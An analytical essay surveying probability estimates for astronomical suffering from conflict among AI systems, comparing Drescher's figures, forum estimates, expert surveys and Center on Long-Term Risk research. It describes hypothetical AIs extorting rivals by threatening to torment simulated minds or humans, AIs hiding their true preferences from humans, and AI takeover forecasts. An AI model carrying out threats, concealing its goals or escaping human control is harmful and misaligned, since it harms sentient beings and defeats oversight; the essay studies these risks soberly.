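# Probability estimates for suffering outcomes from conflict among AI systems

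## What counts as a suffering outcome from AI conflict

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of an event that causes suffering in cosmically significant amounts. One possible cause is conflict among powerful AI systems, such as war, threats that one of them carries out, or some other destructive rivalry. The idea dates from the 2010s. In its profile *S-risks*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on suffering risks. Much of the writing comes from two small research groups, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering.

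In a hypothetical example, two AI systems, A and B, each run about half the industry in the solar system, and both want the same asteroid belt. A cares only about how much computing hardware it owns, while B's designers gave it a strong concern for any being that can suffer. A threatens to create a billion conscious simulated minds and torment them for a year unless B withdraws, and it commits to this in a way that B can verify. But B long ago adopted a policy of never giving in to threats, so that nobody would gain by making them, and A has misjudged how firm that policy is. B refuses, and A carries out the threat. A has now used computing power on something it has no use for, and what B most wanted to prevent has happened. The asteroids are still in dispute, though both systems would have been better off dividing them.

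*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, has a version with money. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she demands $1,000 for leaving it alone. If Bob pays, they end with $11,000 and $9,000. If he refuses and she presses it, they end with $9,500 and nothing. Both then do worse than if he had paid, and worse than if she had never asked. This is costly conflict, meaning conflict that every party would have preferred to replace with some available agreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), calls it inefficient after the fact. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's.)

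*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) allows for conflicts in which there is no alternative that all the AI systems involved would prefer. Spite, which is a preference for others being worse off even if it makes oneself worse off too, could cause such a conflict.

### How much suffering it takes

The story of A and B contains both conflict and suffering, but too little suffering to count as a suffering risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use the older definition, which requires "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", far beyond everything that has happened on Earth to date. The meat industry killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020, according to figures that DiGiovanni cites in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Baumann (2018), in *A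 typology of s-risks*, excludes even factory farming because the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. Only a civilisation that spread through space or filled its computers with minds could plausibly produce that much suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that one star could support 10^25 minds, compared with fewer than 10^10 humans alive now.

The later definition, in the August 2019 version of David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), keeps the scale requirement and adds that the suffering must be significant relative to expected future suffering. Expected future suffering is an average over possible futures, weighted by probability, that includes only suffering that life from Earth may be able to influence.

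The change was partly diplomatic. Under the older wording, people could call a galaxy-wide utopia with occasional headaches a suffering risk, which seemed to imply that someone ought to prevent the utopia. Nobody at the Center on Long-Term Risk meant this, and the implication put off people with other moral priorities. The older wording also weakened the term by including outcomes that even those most concerned about suffering would not spend time on.

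A war between AI systems can meet the older definition but not the later one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a war causes a thousand times as much suffering as has ever occurred on Earth. It meets the older definition. But if expected future suffering is a million times Earth's total so far, the war accounts for only 0.1% of it and arguably doesn't meet the later definition. The later definition also makes probabilities harder to estimate, because expected future suffering is an average over possible futures. A forecaster therefore needs a view on how likely the bad futures are before deciding which wars qualify.

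Both versions remain in use. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, uses the astronomical-scale wording and includes futures in which many lives are horrible and others go well. 80,000 Hours warns that the likelihood of s-risks depends largely on the definition, and that people often use the term for something even narrower, a future worse than human extinction.

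### Where conflict fits among the causes

Baumann sorts suffering risks by how they come about. Incidental risks arise when the most efficient way to pursue a goal causes suffering as a side effect, as on factory farms. Agential risks arise when an agent causes suffering on purpose. Natural risks involve no powerful agent; an example would be wild animals suffering on many planets. Baumann classes large-scale war as an agential risk, along with threats to bring about worst-case outcomes unless an enemy yields. DiGiovanni puts conflict between AI systems in the same category.

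"Agential" suffering includes harm done deliberately as a means to another goal. A torments its billion minds to get asteroids, not for pleasure. DiGiovanni likewise says that AI systems in general might create suffering as a tactic, although none of them wants it for its own sake. Because the word "agential" brings sadism and hatred to mind, someone who reasonably thinks few AI systems will be sadists may wrongly dismiss the whole category. Max Daniel, in the talk behind the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), listed conflict separately from evil intent, which he thought was a tiny part of the problem. The rarity of cruel goals is therefore a good reason to lower an estimate for malevolent AI, but a much weaker reason to lower one for conflict.

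War could also cause suffering that nobody intends. An AI system might run detailed simulations of its opponents to predict their next move, and the simulated minds might suffer. In Baumann's scheme that suffering is incidental, even though the war caused it. An estimate for AI conflict should therefore include this suffering, which an estimate for agential risks would leave out.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

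Powerful AI could lead to human extinction, a loss of human control, a war that destroys a great deal of value, or a future worse than extinction. People can easily cite a probability for one of these outcomes as if it were for another. The term "existential risk" has added to the confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 to cover both the end of intelligent life from Earth and any permanent, drastic loss of its potential. Althaus and Gloor complain that this definition groups futures full of suffering with those that are merely empty.

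Human extinction would end human suffering, but it would not rule out a suffering risk. An AI system that had killed everyone could keep developing technology, as 80,000 Hours points out, and animals or digital minds could still be harmed. The usual benchmark for "worse than extinction" is therefore a future in which humanity dies out and nothing replaces it.

Humans could also survive losing control to AI. Sotala and Gloor describe "value extinction", in which some form of humanity survives but an AI runs the future by values that everyone alive today would consider worthless. Such a future might contain hardly any suffering or an enormous amount, depending on what the AI builds. It also requires only one AI, so a forecast of lost control is of little use for estimating the probability of conflict among AI systems.

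The wars that Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni are concerned about include those that use up resources which would otherwise have gone into things people value. If two fleets of unfeeling machines wrecked each other's factories until nothing in the solar system worked, the loss could be immense without anyone suffering. They treat worse-than-extinction outcomes separately, and say that preventing conflict might still be worthwhile even if humans had already lost control of AI permanently, because it could make those outcomes less likely.

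Whether a future is worse than extinction is partly a moral question. In his talk, Daniel mentions a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Whether it is better than an empty universe depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering, which Althaus and Gloor call the "normative exchange rate". Someone who thinks one unit of happiness offsets one unit of suffering values Daniel's universe at 3 − 1 = 2, which is better than extinction. Someone who thinks it takes ten units values it at 3 − 10 = −7, which is worse. The universe is better than extinction only if the rate is below three. On some views no such rate exists, because no amount of happiness makes up for suffering as bad as torture.

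Sotala and Gloor call it a "net suffering outcome" when, at some point in time, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering symmetrically, might accept such a period if it led to a much larger happy population later. The outcome is "pan-generational" if unhappy lives are the majority among everyone who will ever live, and a classical utilitarian would want to avoid that under all circumstances.

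Two forecasters could agree on every physical detail of the future and still give different probabilities for an outcome worse than extinction. They have less reason to disagree about the probability of vast suffering, because estimating it doesn't require weighing suffering against happiness.

### Probability without precedent

Powerful AI systems have never fought a war with one another, so there are no past cases to count. Baumann accepts that conventional evidence-based methods do not straightforwardly apply when there is no comparable past event and no clear feedback. A probability in this setting is a degree of belief, a number for how strongly someone expects the event given all they know. It must be consistent with their other probabilities. For example, a forecaster cannot consistently consider a war between AI systems more likely than the existence of two AI systems. If the evidence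 does not support one specific number, a forecaster may use a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability.

Degrees of belief can still be based on evidence. Daniel rejected the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell should determine how people live. He argued that Pascal took his hell from one arbitrarily chosen set of scriptures, whereas a forecaster of suffering risks starts from scientific theories and general knowledge of the world and spreads probability over the futures they make plausible. This seems to describe the method correctly, but it doesn't settle how high the resulting probabilities should be.

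Intuitive estimates of likelihood are unreliable and can be too low or too high. People judge likelihood by how easily an example comes to mind, and Daniel infers that they underrate things that have never happened. Baumann warns that the same bias makes a scenario seem more representative than it is to someone who has just read about it in detail. The story of A and B may have this effect.

The Center for Reducing Suffering and Althaus and Gloor add that even if each scenario is improbable, the chance that at least one happens may not be small. With purely illustrative figures of a hundred independent scenarios at one in a thousand each, the chance of at least one is about 9.5 percent. But the argument concerns suffering risks of every kind, while an estimate for AI conflict can draw only on the scenarios that involve conflict, and each of those needs several things to go wrong together.

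Many apparent disagreements come from confusing conditional and unconditional probabilities. A conditional probability assumes that something else has happened. An example is the probability of a war that causes vast suffering, given that several AI systems come to hold comparable power. To get the unconditional probability of such a war, one multiplies that figure by the probability that several systems do come to hold comparable power, so the result can never be larger than the conditional probability.

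*Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the likelihood of suffering risks (s-risks) as a fraction of the likelihood of a multipolar takeoff, a rise of advanced AI that leaves several systems with comparable power. The fraction has to be multiplied by the probability of such a takeoff, so quoting it alone overstates the risk. It is also not strictly a conditional probability, because a lone AI could cause s-risks too. The share from that scenario would have to be subtracted before the fraction could be read as the probability of s-risks given a multipolar takeoff.

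### The four conditions

An estimate of vast suffering from AI conflict has to cover four conditions, whether or not the forecaster spells them out.

1. Several powerful AI systems exist at the same time, and none of them can simply overrule the rest.
2. They fall into serious conflict, because they cannot reach a settlement or do not want one.
3. The conflict produces suffering. Beings that can suffer are within reach, and the fighting or the carried-out threats harm them.
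4. The suffering is vast by the standard of whichever definition the forecaster has adopted.

The first condition fails if one system takes control of everything. Bostrom calls such a single top-level decision-maker a "singleton". It might cause terrible suffering through indifference, but it would have no rival to fight. The third condition depends partly on whether minds that run on computers can suffer, which philosophers have not settled. If such minds cannot suffer, only living creatures could be victims. A and B meet the first three conditions but not the fourth.

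Each condition presupposes the ones before it, so a forecaster has to estimate its probability assuming that the earlier ones hold. This can change the estimate a good deal, because AI systems that have gone to war are more likely than most to be spiteful or reckless with threats, and those traits make the war more likely to cause suffering.

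## The few published numbers and what each one measures

When someone asked on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whether anyone had estimated the likelihood of s-risks, one reply was that there were no estimates, or at least no public ones. That is still almost true for AI conflict. Dawn Drescher appears to be the only person who has published a probability for vast suffering that comes mostly from conflict among AI systems, and her estimate takes up a few lines of a forum post. Many other figures look relevant but concern human deaths, loss of control, or suffering caused by a single AI without a rival.

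### Drescher's estimate

Drescher wrote the LessWrong essay on complacency about AI hell after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. She wanted to know why so few people in AI safety prioritize s-risks, and she described the post as quick and dirty. She considers a multipolar takeoff very likely, maybe 90%, and s-risks maybe 1–10% as likely as a multipolar takeoff. She combines these into a total estimate of 0.1–10% for the period from the time of writing until shortly after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

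Drescher's 90% estimate depends on how fast AI improves. If one system could go from ordinary to overwhelmingly powerful within minutes, its rivals would have no time to respond. She thought the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had been quite slow, and as long as progress stayed slow, she expected to keep shifting her view towards a takeoff lasting months or years. She accepted that progress could speed up at any moment. In a later answer under the same post, she said that a closer arms race also makes a multipolar takeoff more likely.

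She justifies the 1–10% estimate by arguing that once several AIs exist, one failure of coordination can be enough to start a war. She grants that AIs may generally be great at coordinating with each other. But a single AI that isn't could ruin coordination for the rest, and it might need only about 1% of their power.

The 1% matters because it increases the number of systems that could start a war. Suppose, with invented figures, that five leading AIs each have an independent 5% chance of being uncooperative. The chance that at least one is uncooperative is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If fifty smaller systems with the same independent 5% chance can also start a war, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95^55, or about 94%.

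This is a decent argument for expecting a war at some point, but a weaker one for expecting an s-risk. A system with 1% of the others' power may be able to start a fight without doing much damage, and the others have good reason to contain it. Drescher also doesn't explain, where she gives the estimate, why a war would cause vast suffering. Her 90% covers the first of the four conditions, that several powerful AIs exist at once, and the 1–10% covers the other three together. Her figures are therefore consistent with very different views of how often a war would cause vast suffering. If she thought a serious war had a 50% chance given a multipolar takeoff, the 1–10% would mean that 2–20% of such wars cause vast suffering, whereas a 10% chance of war would make it 10–100%.

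The estimate also covers s-risks from a lone AI, but it seems fair to read it as mostly about conflict, because Drescher writes that averting s-risks mostly means preventing zero-sum conflict among AIs. In the discussion she explained that a conflict needs at least two parties, and that humans are too weak and uncoordinated to be much of an adversary. She was therefore less worried about a takeoff by one AI, though she was unsure and called this view perhaps a bit naive. If she is right, lone AIs account for little of her total, and her fraction is close to a true conditional probability.

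Her inputs and her total do not quite match:

- 90% × 1% = 0.9%
- 90% × 10% = 9%

The upper end of her stated range, 10%, is the 9% rounded up, but the lower end, 0.1%, is a ninth of the 0.9% that her lowest inputs give. To get 0.1%, she would need either to keep the 90% and make s-risks about 0.11% as likely as a multipolar takeoff, or to keep the 1% and give a multipolar takeoff only a 10% chance. She doesn't say which she had in mind. Perhaps she widened the range because she didn't fully trust her inputs, which would be sensible. Her stated range spans a factor of 100, compared with 10 for the product of her inputs, and its geometric midpoint is 1% instead of about 2.8%.

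Her wording is also more alarming than her numbers. She describes s-risks as only a bit less likely than multipolar takeoffs, but her estimate of 1–10% as likely means ten to a hundred times less likely. In her later answer, she put s-risk at a tenth of the risk of a multipolar takeoff and called this a wild guess. Multiplied by the 90%, that gives 9%, the most her original inputs allow.

Drescher sets no threshold for how much suffering counts, so it is unclear which definition of an s-risk the figure fits. The figure also covers a limited period, which excludes a war between AI civilisations a thousand years from now. Her probability for all future time should therefore be at least as high as the published one, and possibly much higher.

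The difference between a 0.1% and a 10% chance probably didn't matter much to her. She would accept one second of extreme suffering in exchange for about ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300 million, though she says the ratio is unstable. Before accounting for probability, she reckons that work on s-risks is 10^12 times as valuable as other work on existential risk. If s-risks are ten times less likely than extinction, the factor is still 10^11. These ratios don't affect how likely an s-risk is, but they explain why a rough guess was enough for her. Someone who weighs suffering and happiness more evenly would need a much better estimate.

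### Ten to a hundred AIs

A commenter in another LessWrong discussion suggested that if at least one AI is aligned, meaning that it wants what humans want, other AIs may have an incentive to blackmail it by threatening living humans with terrible suffering. The likelihood of s-risks would then depend on the likelihood of a multipolar outcome. This claim doesn't include a probability.

Another participant asked for a probability and pointed out that several things would have to happen before the blackmail could. People would have to solve alignment, and a second AI would have to appear before the first could take control of everything. The second AI would also have to prefer blackmail to its other options. If it threatened simulated minds instead of living people, it would have to work out what makes a simulation conscious and prove this to its victim, since threatening minds that feel nothing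 would not work. The commenter answered that the blackmail becomes likely in a multipolar scenario with 10–100 AIs.

"Likely" could mean anything from just over half to near certainty, and it applies only if that many AIs already exist. It also describes blackmail, which hurts nobody if the aligned AI gives in or the blackmailer is bluffing. If the blackmailer carries out the threat, the victims would be the people alive at the time, perhaps eight billion of them. That would be worse than anything in human history, but it might not meet the scale condition for an s-risk unless it lasted for an enormously long time.

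The commenter added that AIs would foresee the danger and hide their real preferences, so that neither humans nor other AIs could tell which ones were aligned. This seems to count against the original claim, because a blackmailer needs to know who cares about the hostages.

### Suffering without a war

This exchange took place under an essay about suffering that a superintelligence might inflict on people alive when it takes over. A footnote in the essay gives the smallest figure in the discussion, a probability below 10^−60. The calculation uses a rule from the theory of induction that halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. If describing a future in which an AI simulates conscious minds takes more than 200 bits, the starting probability is below 2^−200, or about 6 × 10^−61.

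That figure is a prior, a probability assigned before looking at the evidence, and it treats the AI's goal as more or less random. But an AI that makes threats, like A in the dispute over asteroids, doesn't need a goal that involves suffering. The author does consider suffering as a means to other ends, but thinks such speculative reasoning can raise a very low prior only slightly. Someone who doubts that an AI's goals would be close to random has no reason to start with such a low prior, and the author gives several reasons for that doubt, including how much of AI training involves humans.

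People sometimes cite a figure of 1 in 30,000 in discussions of s-risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave it in the forum thread *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*. OpenAI once had a bug that reversed the sign of a language model's reward, so the model learned to write what human raters had marked down most heavily. Participants in the thread worried that the same mistake in a far more powerful AI could make it pursue the opposite of human values. Kokotajlo said he would have started at about 1 in 3,000, but he cut this tenfold after another participant argued that developers would notice and turn the system off. He allowed for an order of magnitude of error either way, which gives a range of 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 3,000.

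The same participant put the chance at under one in a million for a different event, in which an AI starts with no knowledge, trains on a reversed objective, and kills everyone before anyone notices. Neither of these estimates involves a second AI. Kokotajlo's figure is about 0.003%, thirty times lower than the bottom of Drescher's range, but the two measure different things.

Interviewers have rarely asked AI researchers about suffering separately from extinction. One exception is a 2011 interview with Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind, which appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. The interviewer asked about "negative" outcomes (human extinction) and "extremely negative" ones (humans suffer). Legg said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. But he thought prolonged suffering "quite unlikely", and then described a superintelligent machine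 that decides to get rid of humanity. So the 5–50% can't be his estimate for prolonged suffering, and he was picturing one machine against humans rather than a war between machines.

Brian Tomasik, Magnus Vinding and Tobias Baumann, who have written the most about s-risks, appear to have published no probability for suffering from AI conflict. When a reader asked for the most likely reason that s-risks are not worth working on, Baumann answered that they might turn out to be too unlikely, or too far in the future to affect now. He didn't currently believe either, so his own figure is presumably not tiny, but one can infer little else.

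Baumann also mentioned David Althaus's "E-ratio", the ratio of happiness to suffering that someone expects in the future. A pessimistic ratio doesn't show how likely a war is, because a small chance of an enormous war can produce the same ratio as a near certainty of many small cruelties.

### Forecasts of extinction and lost control

Far more people have estimated the probability of AI catastrophe in general than of suffering from conflict among AI systems. In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that there was a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future within the same ten years. He asked readers to treat the figures as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 33% one day and 66% another.

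Readers asked him how likely s-risks are, and how the non-lethal bad futures divide between ordinary dictatorship and something like maximal torture, but his list has no figure for either. His figures do imply a probability of at least 26% (46% minus 20%) for futures in which most people survive the first ten years but something has gone permanently wrong. A conflict that left the world in a state worse than extinction would surely count as irreversibly messing up the future, so his probability for one in those ten years is at most 46%, which is high enough to be consistent with almost any view about conflict.

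AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine learning researchers, found that the median researcher in one large survey seemed to put 5–10% on extinction from human-level AI. The group separately lists destructive competition, which AI might intensify, as a possible route to catastrophe. It classes the survey result as general evidence that doesn't point to any specific scenario. Researchers could have answered 5% whether they expected AIs to fight over Earth or a single AI to poison everybody.

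The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on mostly short-range questions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts until the end of October. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The median superforecaster put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

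The organisers defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. Both questions therefore cover only human deaths, and a forecaster who expected trillions of digital minds to suffer while humans were unaffected would have had to answer zero. One argument the teams gave for higher risk was that AI systems might fight each other for resources, with humans as collateral damage, but forecasters did not have to say how much of their probability came from such conflict.

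In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34.1%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the mean was higher than the median partly because nine respondents answered 70% or above.

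The question doesn't mention AI. One respondent said most of their probability came from the wider effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad at all. Others did not count a future as disempowerment if human values still shaped it. Part of the 25% therefore covers futures that some respondents would be content with. Critics pointed out that people who attend such a summit are more worried than most.

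### Questions that mention war

Researchers have occasionally asked directly about war, but between humans rather than AI systems. In August 2020, 75 researchers from AI safety and governance organisations answered a survey that asked them to assume AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Those invited included people from the Center on Long-Term Risk. One scenario, "War", was described as a war between humans that developments in AI had made worse. The median estimates were 10–12.5% for the five named scenarios and 20% for "other".

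None of the survey's options was a war between AI systems. One scenario involved several AIs, but they seek influence at humanity's expense. Respondents worried about AIs fighting each other would probably have chosen "other", which also covered every other unlisted scenario. Respondents also disagreed widely and had little confidence in their answers. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, and the median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

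Multiplying the summit's median of 25% by 10–12.5% for war gives 2.5–3.1%, which is well within Drescher's range, but the agreement is a coincidence and not independent support. The 25% covers disempowerment from any cause, while the 10–12.5% is a share of catastrophes caused by AI, and the war it refers to is between people rather than AI systems.

The same problem affects a figure from the philosopher Toby Ord, which Michael Aird includes in a database of existential risk estimates last updated in May 2020. Ord thought that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to go to war with each other. He put the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points. This figure does measure how much risk comes from conflict, but the conflict is between human states and the risk includes every kind of existential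 risk.

None of the database's AI entries is a probability of suffering or of war between AI systems. One comes from a 2017 survey of AI researchers, who gave 5% to a long-run outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g. extinction)". Unusually, that category is wide enough to include futures worse than extinction. The 5% is therefore a rough upper limit on the probability those respondents gave to such futures, assuming they considered them. Most probably didn't, because extinction was the only example.

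In 2020, James Fodor put existential risk from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at 0.05%. According to Aird's notes, Fodor considered only one pathway and left out competition between powerful AIs, so his figure is not evidence that AI conflict is unlikely. He said that readers shouldn't take his estimates very seriously. Aird also lists an estimate of around 1% from Alexey Turchin, but it is for extinction through nuclear war or a doomsday machine. The forecasting platform Metaculus is listed with a median of 1% for there being no living humans in 2100. No platform seems to have run a question on suffering from AI conflict.

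The closest thing to a suitable template is *We made a map of the Doom Debate* (2026), from a project led by Sean Herrington at the research programme AI Safety Camp. It sets out a tree of scenarios, and each branch has a probability that the scenario happens and a probability of doom if it does. One branch covers danger from multiple AIs. It includes AIs that oppose each other much as rivals over territory do, but also AIs that conspire together against humanity and nations that panic about each other's AI, so a probability for the whole branch wouldn't isolate conflict. The end point is also existential catastrophe of any sort, rather than suffering in particular.

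### Why extinction figures do not convert

One might hope to start from an extinction forecast and adjust it. The calculation needs two further probabilities, and nobody has published either. Call extinction E and a worse-than-extinction AI conflict W. Then:

P(W) = P(E) × P(W given E) + P(not E) × P(W given not E)

Suppose, for illustration, that such a conflict has a 10% chance if humanity dies out and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't. With the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, the total is 0.038% + 0.0996%, or about 0.14%. With the experts' 3%, it is 0.3% + 0.097%, or about 0.40%. The experts' extinction estimate is almost eight times the superforecasters', but the resulting figure for conflict is less than three times as high. Most of the superforecasters' total comes from futures in which humanity survives.

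Different invented figures give a very different answer. If the chance of such a conflict is 0.01% given extinction and a tenth of that given survival, both groups end up at about 0.001%. The risk could also be higher than an extinction forecast, because people can survive while other beings suffer. A forecast that includes disempowerment comes closer to an upper limit, since AIs fighting a catastrophic war have probably escaped human control. But rival governments could order their AIs into such a war while remaining in charge, and the worst of it could come after 2100.

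### The figures side by side

| Source | Event | Condition or time span | Figure | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drescher | Multipolar takeoff | None stated | About 90% | Slow progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
| Drescher | S-risk, as a fraction of the risk of multipolar takeoff | None stated | 1–10%; later one tenth | One coordination failure can start a war; the later figure is a "wild guess" |
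| Drescher | S-risk, mostly from AI conflict | Until shortly after superintelligence | 0.1–10% | Personal judgment |
| LessWrong commenter | Blackmail of an aligned AI through threats to living humans | 10–100 AIs exist | "Likely" | Other AIs' incentive to blackmail |
| Kokotajlo, in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* | AI pursues the reverse of human values because of a bug | None stated | 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten | A similar bug at OpenAI |
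| Legg, in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* | Prolonged human suffering from AI | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | "Quite unlikely" | Personal judgment |
| Christiano | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | Best guess |
| AI Impacts | Extinction from human-level AI | None stated | Median 5–10% | Survey of machine learning researchers |
| Hadshar | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | Median 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (experts) | 2022 tournament with team discussion |
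| Summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34.1% | 59 answers, February 2026 |
| Safety and governance researchers | War between humans, made worse by AI | AI has caused an existential catastrophe | Median 10–12.5% | 75 responses, August 2020 |
| AI researchers, in Aird | "Extremely bad (e.g. extinction)" outcome of advanced AI | Long run | 5% | 2017 survey |
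| Fodor, in Aird | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, leaving out competition between AIs | Next 100 years | 0.05% | Reply to Ord's higher estimate |

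## Researchers who rank conflict high but give no number

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk think AI conflict is among the most worrying sources of future suffering, but they appear not to have published a probability for it. In a 2019 research agenda for the group, Jesse Clifton wrote that s-risks from conflict were among the most important, tractable and neglected. He suggested that strategic threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. For example, one agent might threaten to torment a billion minds, which would sway another agent only if it cared about the victims. Clifton cited the Cold War as a historical precedent for strategic threats. He included threats from humans with AI assistance, so his judgment covers somewhat more than conflict between AI systems.

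In a 2021 summary of the Center on Long-Term Risk's work, Clifton wrote that several agential s-risks were among the largest s-risks in expectation. He also thought catastrophic conflict between AI systems was more likely than many people who prioritize the long-run future realize, because some causes of war could affect even very intelligent parties. He acknowledged that some very smart people disagreed, and he assumed the chances were high enough to justify concern rather than making the full argument.

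Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni also assumed in their 2022 sequence that the expected losses from catastrophic conflict were large enough to be worth thinking about, and said they would not argue for this. They then analysed why capable AI systems might fight and what technical work could prevent it. They expected disagreements about the value of such work to be mostly quantitative, including over how likely and how large different conflicts would be. The sequence helps explain how a conflict could start, but it is not evidence that one is likely.

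The Center for Reducing Suffering says there are good reasons to believe that the probability of s-risks is not negligible. This claim covers s-risks of every kind, so it could be true even if conflict contributed almost nothing. The group's priorities are also of little help in estimating conflict's share. According to DiGiovanni, they include moral philosophy that gives special weight to suffering and political reforms that make compromise easier. Such reforms could slow the technological races that lead to conflict, but they could also protect animals and digital minds from neglect. Tobias Baumann doesn't appear to have estimated conflict's share either.

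### Two judgments that sound contradictory

In a 2017 talk for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, Max Daniel argued that s-risks are "not much more unlikely than AI-related extinction risk". In a later guide for the same organisation, DiGiovanni wrote that "the worst s-risks seem much less likely" than risks such as human extinction. This does not necessarily mean that the organisation changed its mind, because DiGiovanni's statement covers only the worst s-risks.

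The two statements are about different sets of outcomes, however. Daniel was talking about all s-risks, including suffering that an AI causes by accident, and conflict was only one of his three routes. DiGiovanni was talking about the worst s-risks. Suppose, with invented figures, that extinction from AI has a probability of 10%, s-risks of all kinds have a probability of 5%, and the worst s-risks account for a hundredth of that 5%, or 0.05%. Both claims are then true, because s-risks of all kinds are half as likely as extinction and the worst ones are 200 times less likely.

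Neither claim gives a probability for conflict. If the total probability of s-risks is 5%, the probability of one from conflict is 1% if conflict accounts for a fifth of them, and 0.005% if it accounts for a thousandth. DiGiovanni's judgment may be the more relevant one, since someone making a threat has a reason to choose whatever the victim dreads most. Conflict could therefore account for a larger share of the worst outcomes than of s-risks in general.

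Daniel's main argument was that s-risks could arise from technologies that people worried about AI extinction were already considering, namely superintelligent AI and artificial sentience (machines that can have experiences, including suffering). He also argued that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle. This is a good reply to someone who dismisses s-risks as science fiction, but it doesn't show that they are nearly as likely as extinction. An AI could kill everyone without any machine being sentient, whereas most of Daniel's examples require sentient machines and some further reason for them to suffer. He seems to have recognised that the argument was incomplete, because he fell back on the weaker claim that the burden of proof is on anyone who worries about extinction from AI but not about s-risks.

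Daniel also made the claim using the older definition of an s-risk, but the published notes now open with the later one. If fewer events meet the later definition, the claim is stronger under that definition than the one he argued for.

DiGiovanni gives two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable. There is no direct empirical evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have incentives to shape the future around goals other than increasing suffering. AI systems in conflict would also want to avoid an outcome that is worse for all of them. But he thinks technological progress could make powerful agents much more able to cause suffering if they ever had a reason to, and that the well-known causes of war between rational humans would apply to AI systems too. He concludes that focusing on the worst cases is plausible only if they are likely enough to matter in practice, a condition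 that a very wide range of probabilities could meet.

### What a ranking can and cannot reveal

Calling conflict one of the largest s-risks "in expectation" is a claim about its probability multiplied by the amount of suffering it would cause. Suppose that conflict has a 0.01% chance of causing a million units of suffering, and an indifferent AI has a 1% chance of causing 5,000 units. The expected suffering is 100 units from conflict and 50 from the indifferent AI, although conflict is a hundred times less likely. Dividing both probabilities by a thousand would not change the ranking. An early reviewer of Clifton's 2019 agenda ranked the causes in much the same way but was far more sceptical. The reviewer wrote that there didn't seem to be many plausible paths to an s-risk, but that conflict and carried-out threats were the most plausible ones.

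Comparisons with extinction work in the same way. If someone judges an outcome to be 1,000 times as bad as extinction, it has the same expected disvalue as extinction at one thousandth of the probability:

probability of the outcome × 1,000 = probability of extinction × 1

With the AI experts' median of 3% for extinction by 2100, the break-even probability is 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, it is 0.00038%, or about 1 in 260,000. The result depends heavily on how bad the outcome is:

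| Badness relative to extinction | Break-even if extinction has a 0.38% chance | Break-even if extinction has a 3% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.038% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 times | 0.00038% | 0.003% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.00000038% | 0.000003% |

The low end of Drescher's range, 0.1%, is about 33 times the break-even probability calculated from the 1,000-fold ratio and the experts' 3%.

The ratio depends on moral views as well as physical facts. Suppose a good future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. A conflict 1,000 times as bad as extinction would have to lose 100,000, leaving a future worth −99,900. For someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally, the conflict would have to produce about a thousand times as much suffering as the good future contains happiness. Someone who gives suffering a thousand times the weight could reach roughly the same ratio with equal amounts.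 In the notes to his talk, Daniel says that his organisation is committed to suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give special importance to reducing suffering. Its researchers could therefore rank conflict very high even if they agreed with everyone else about its probability.

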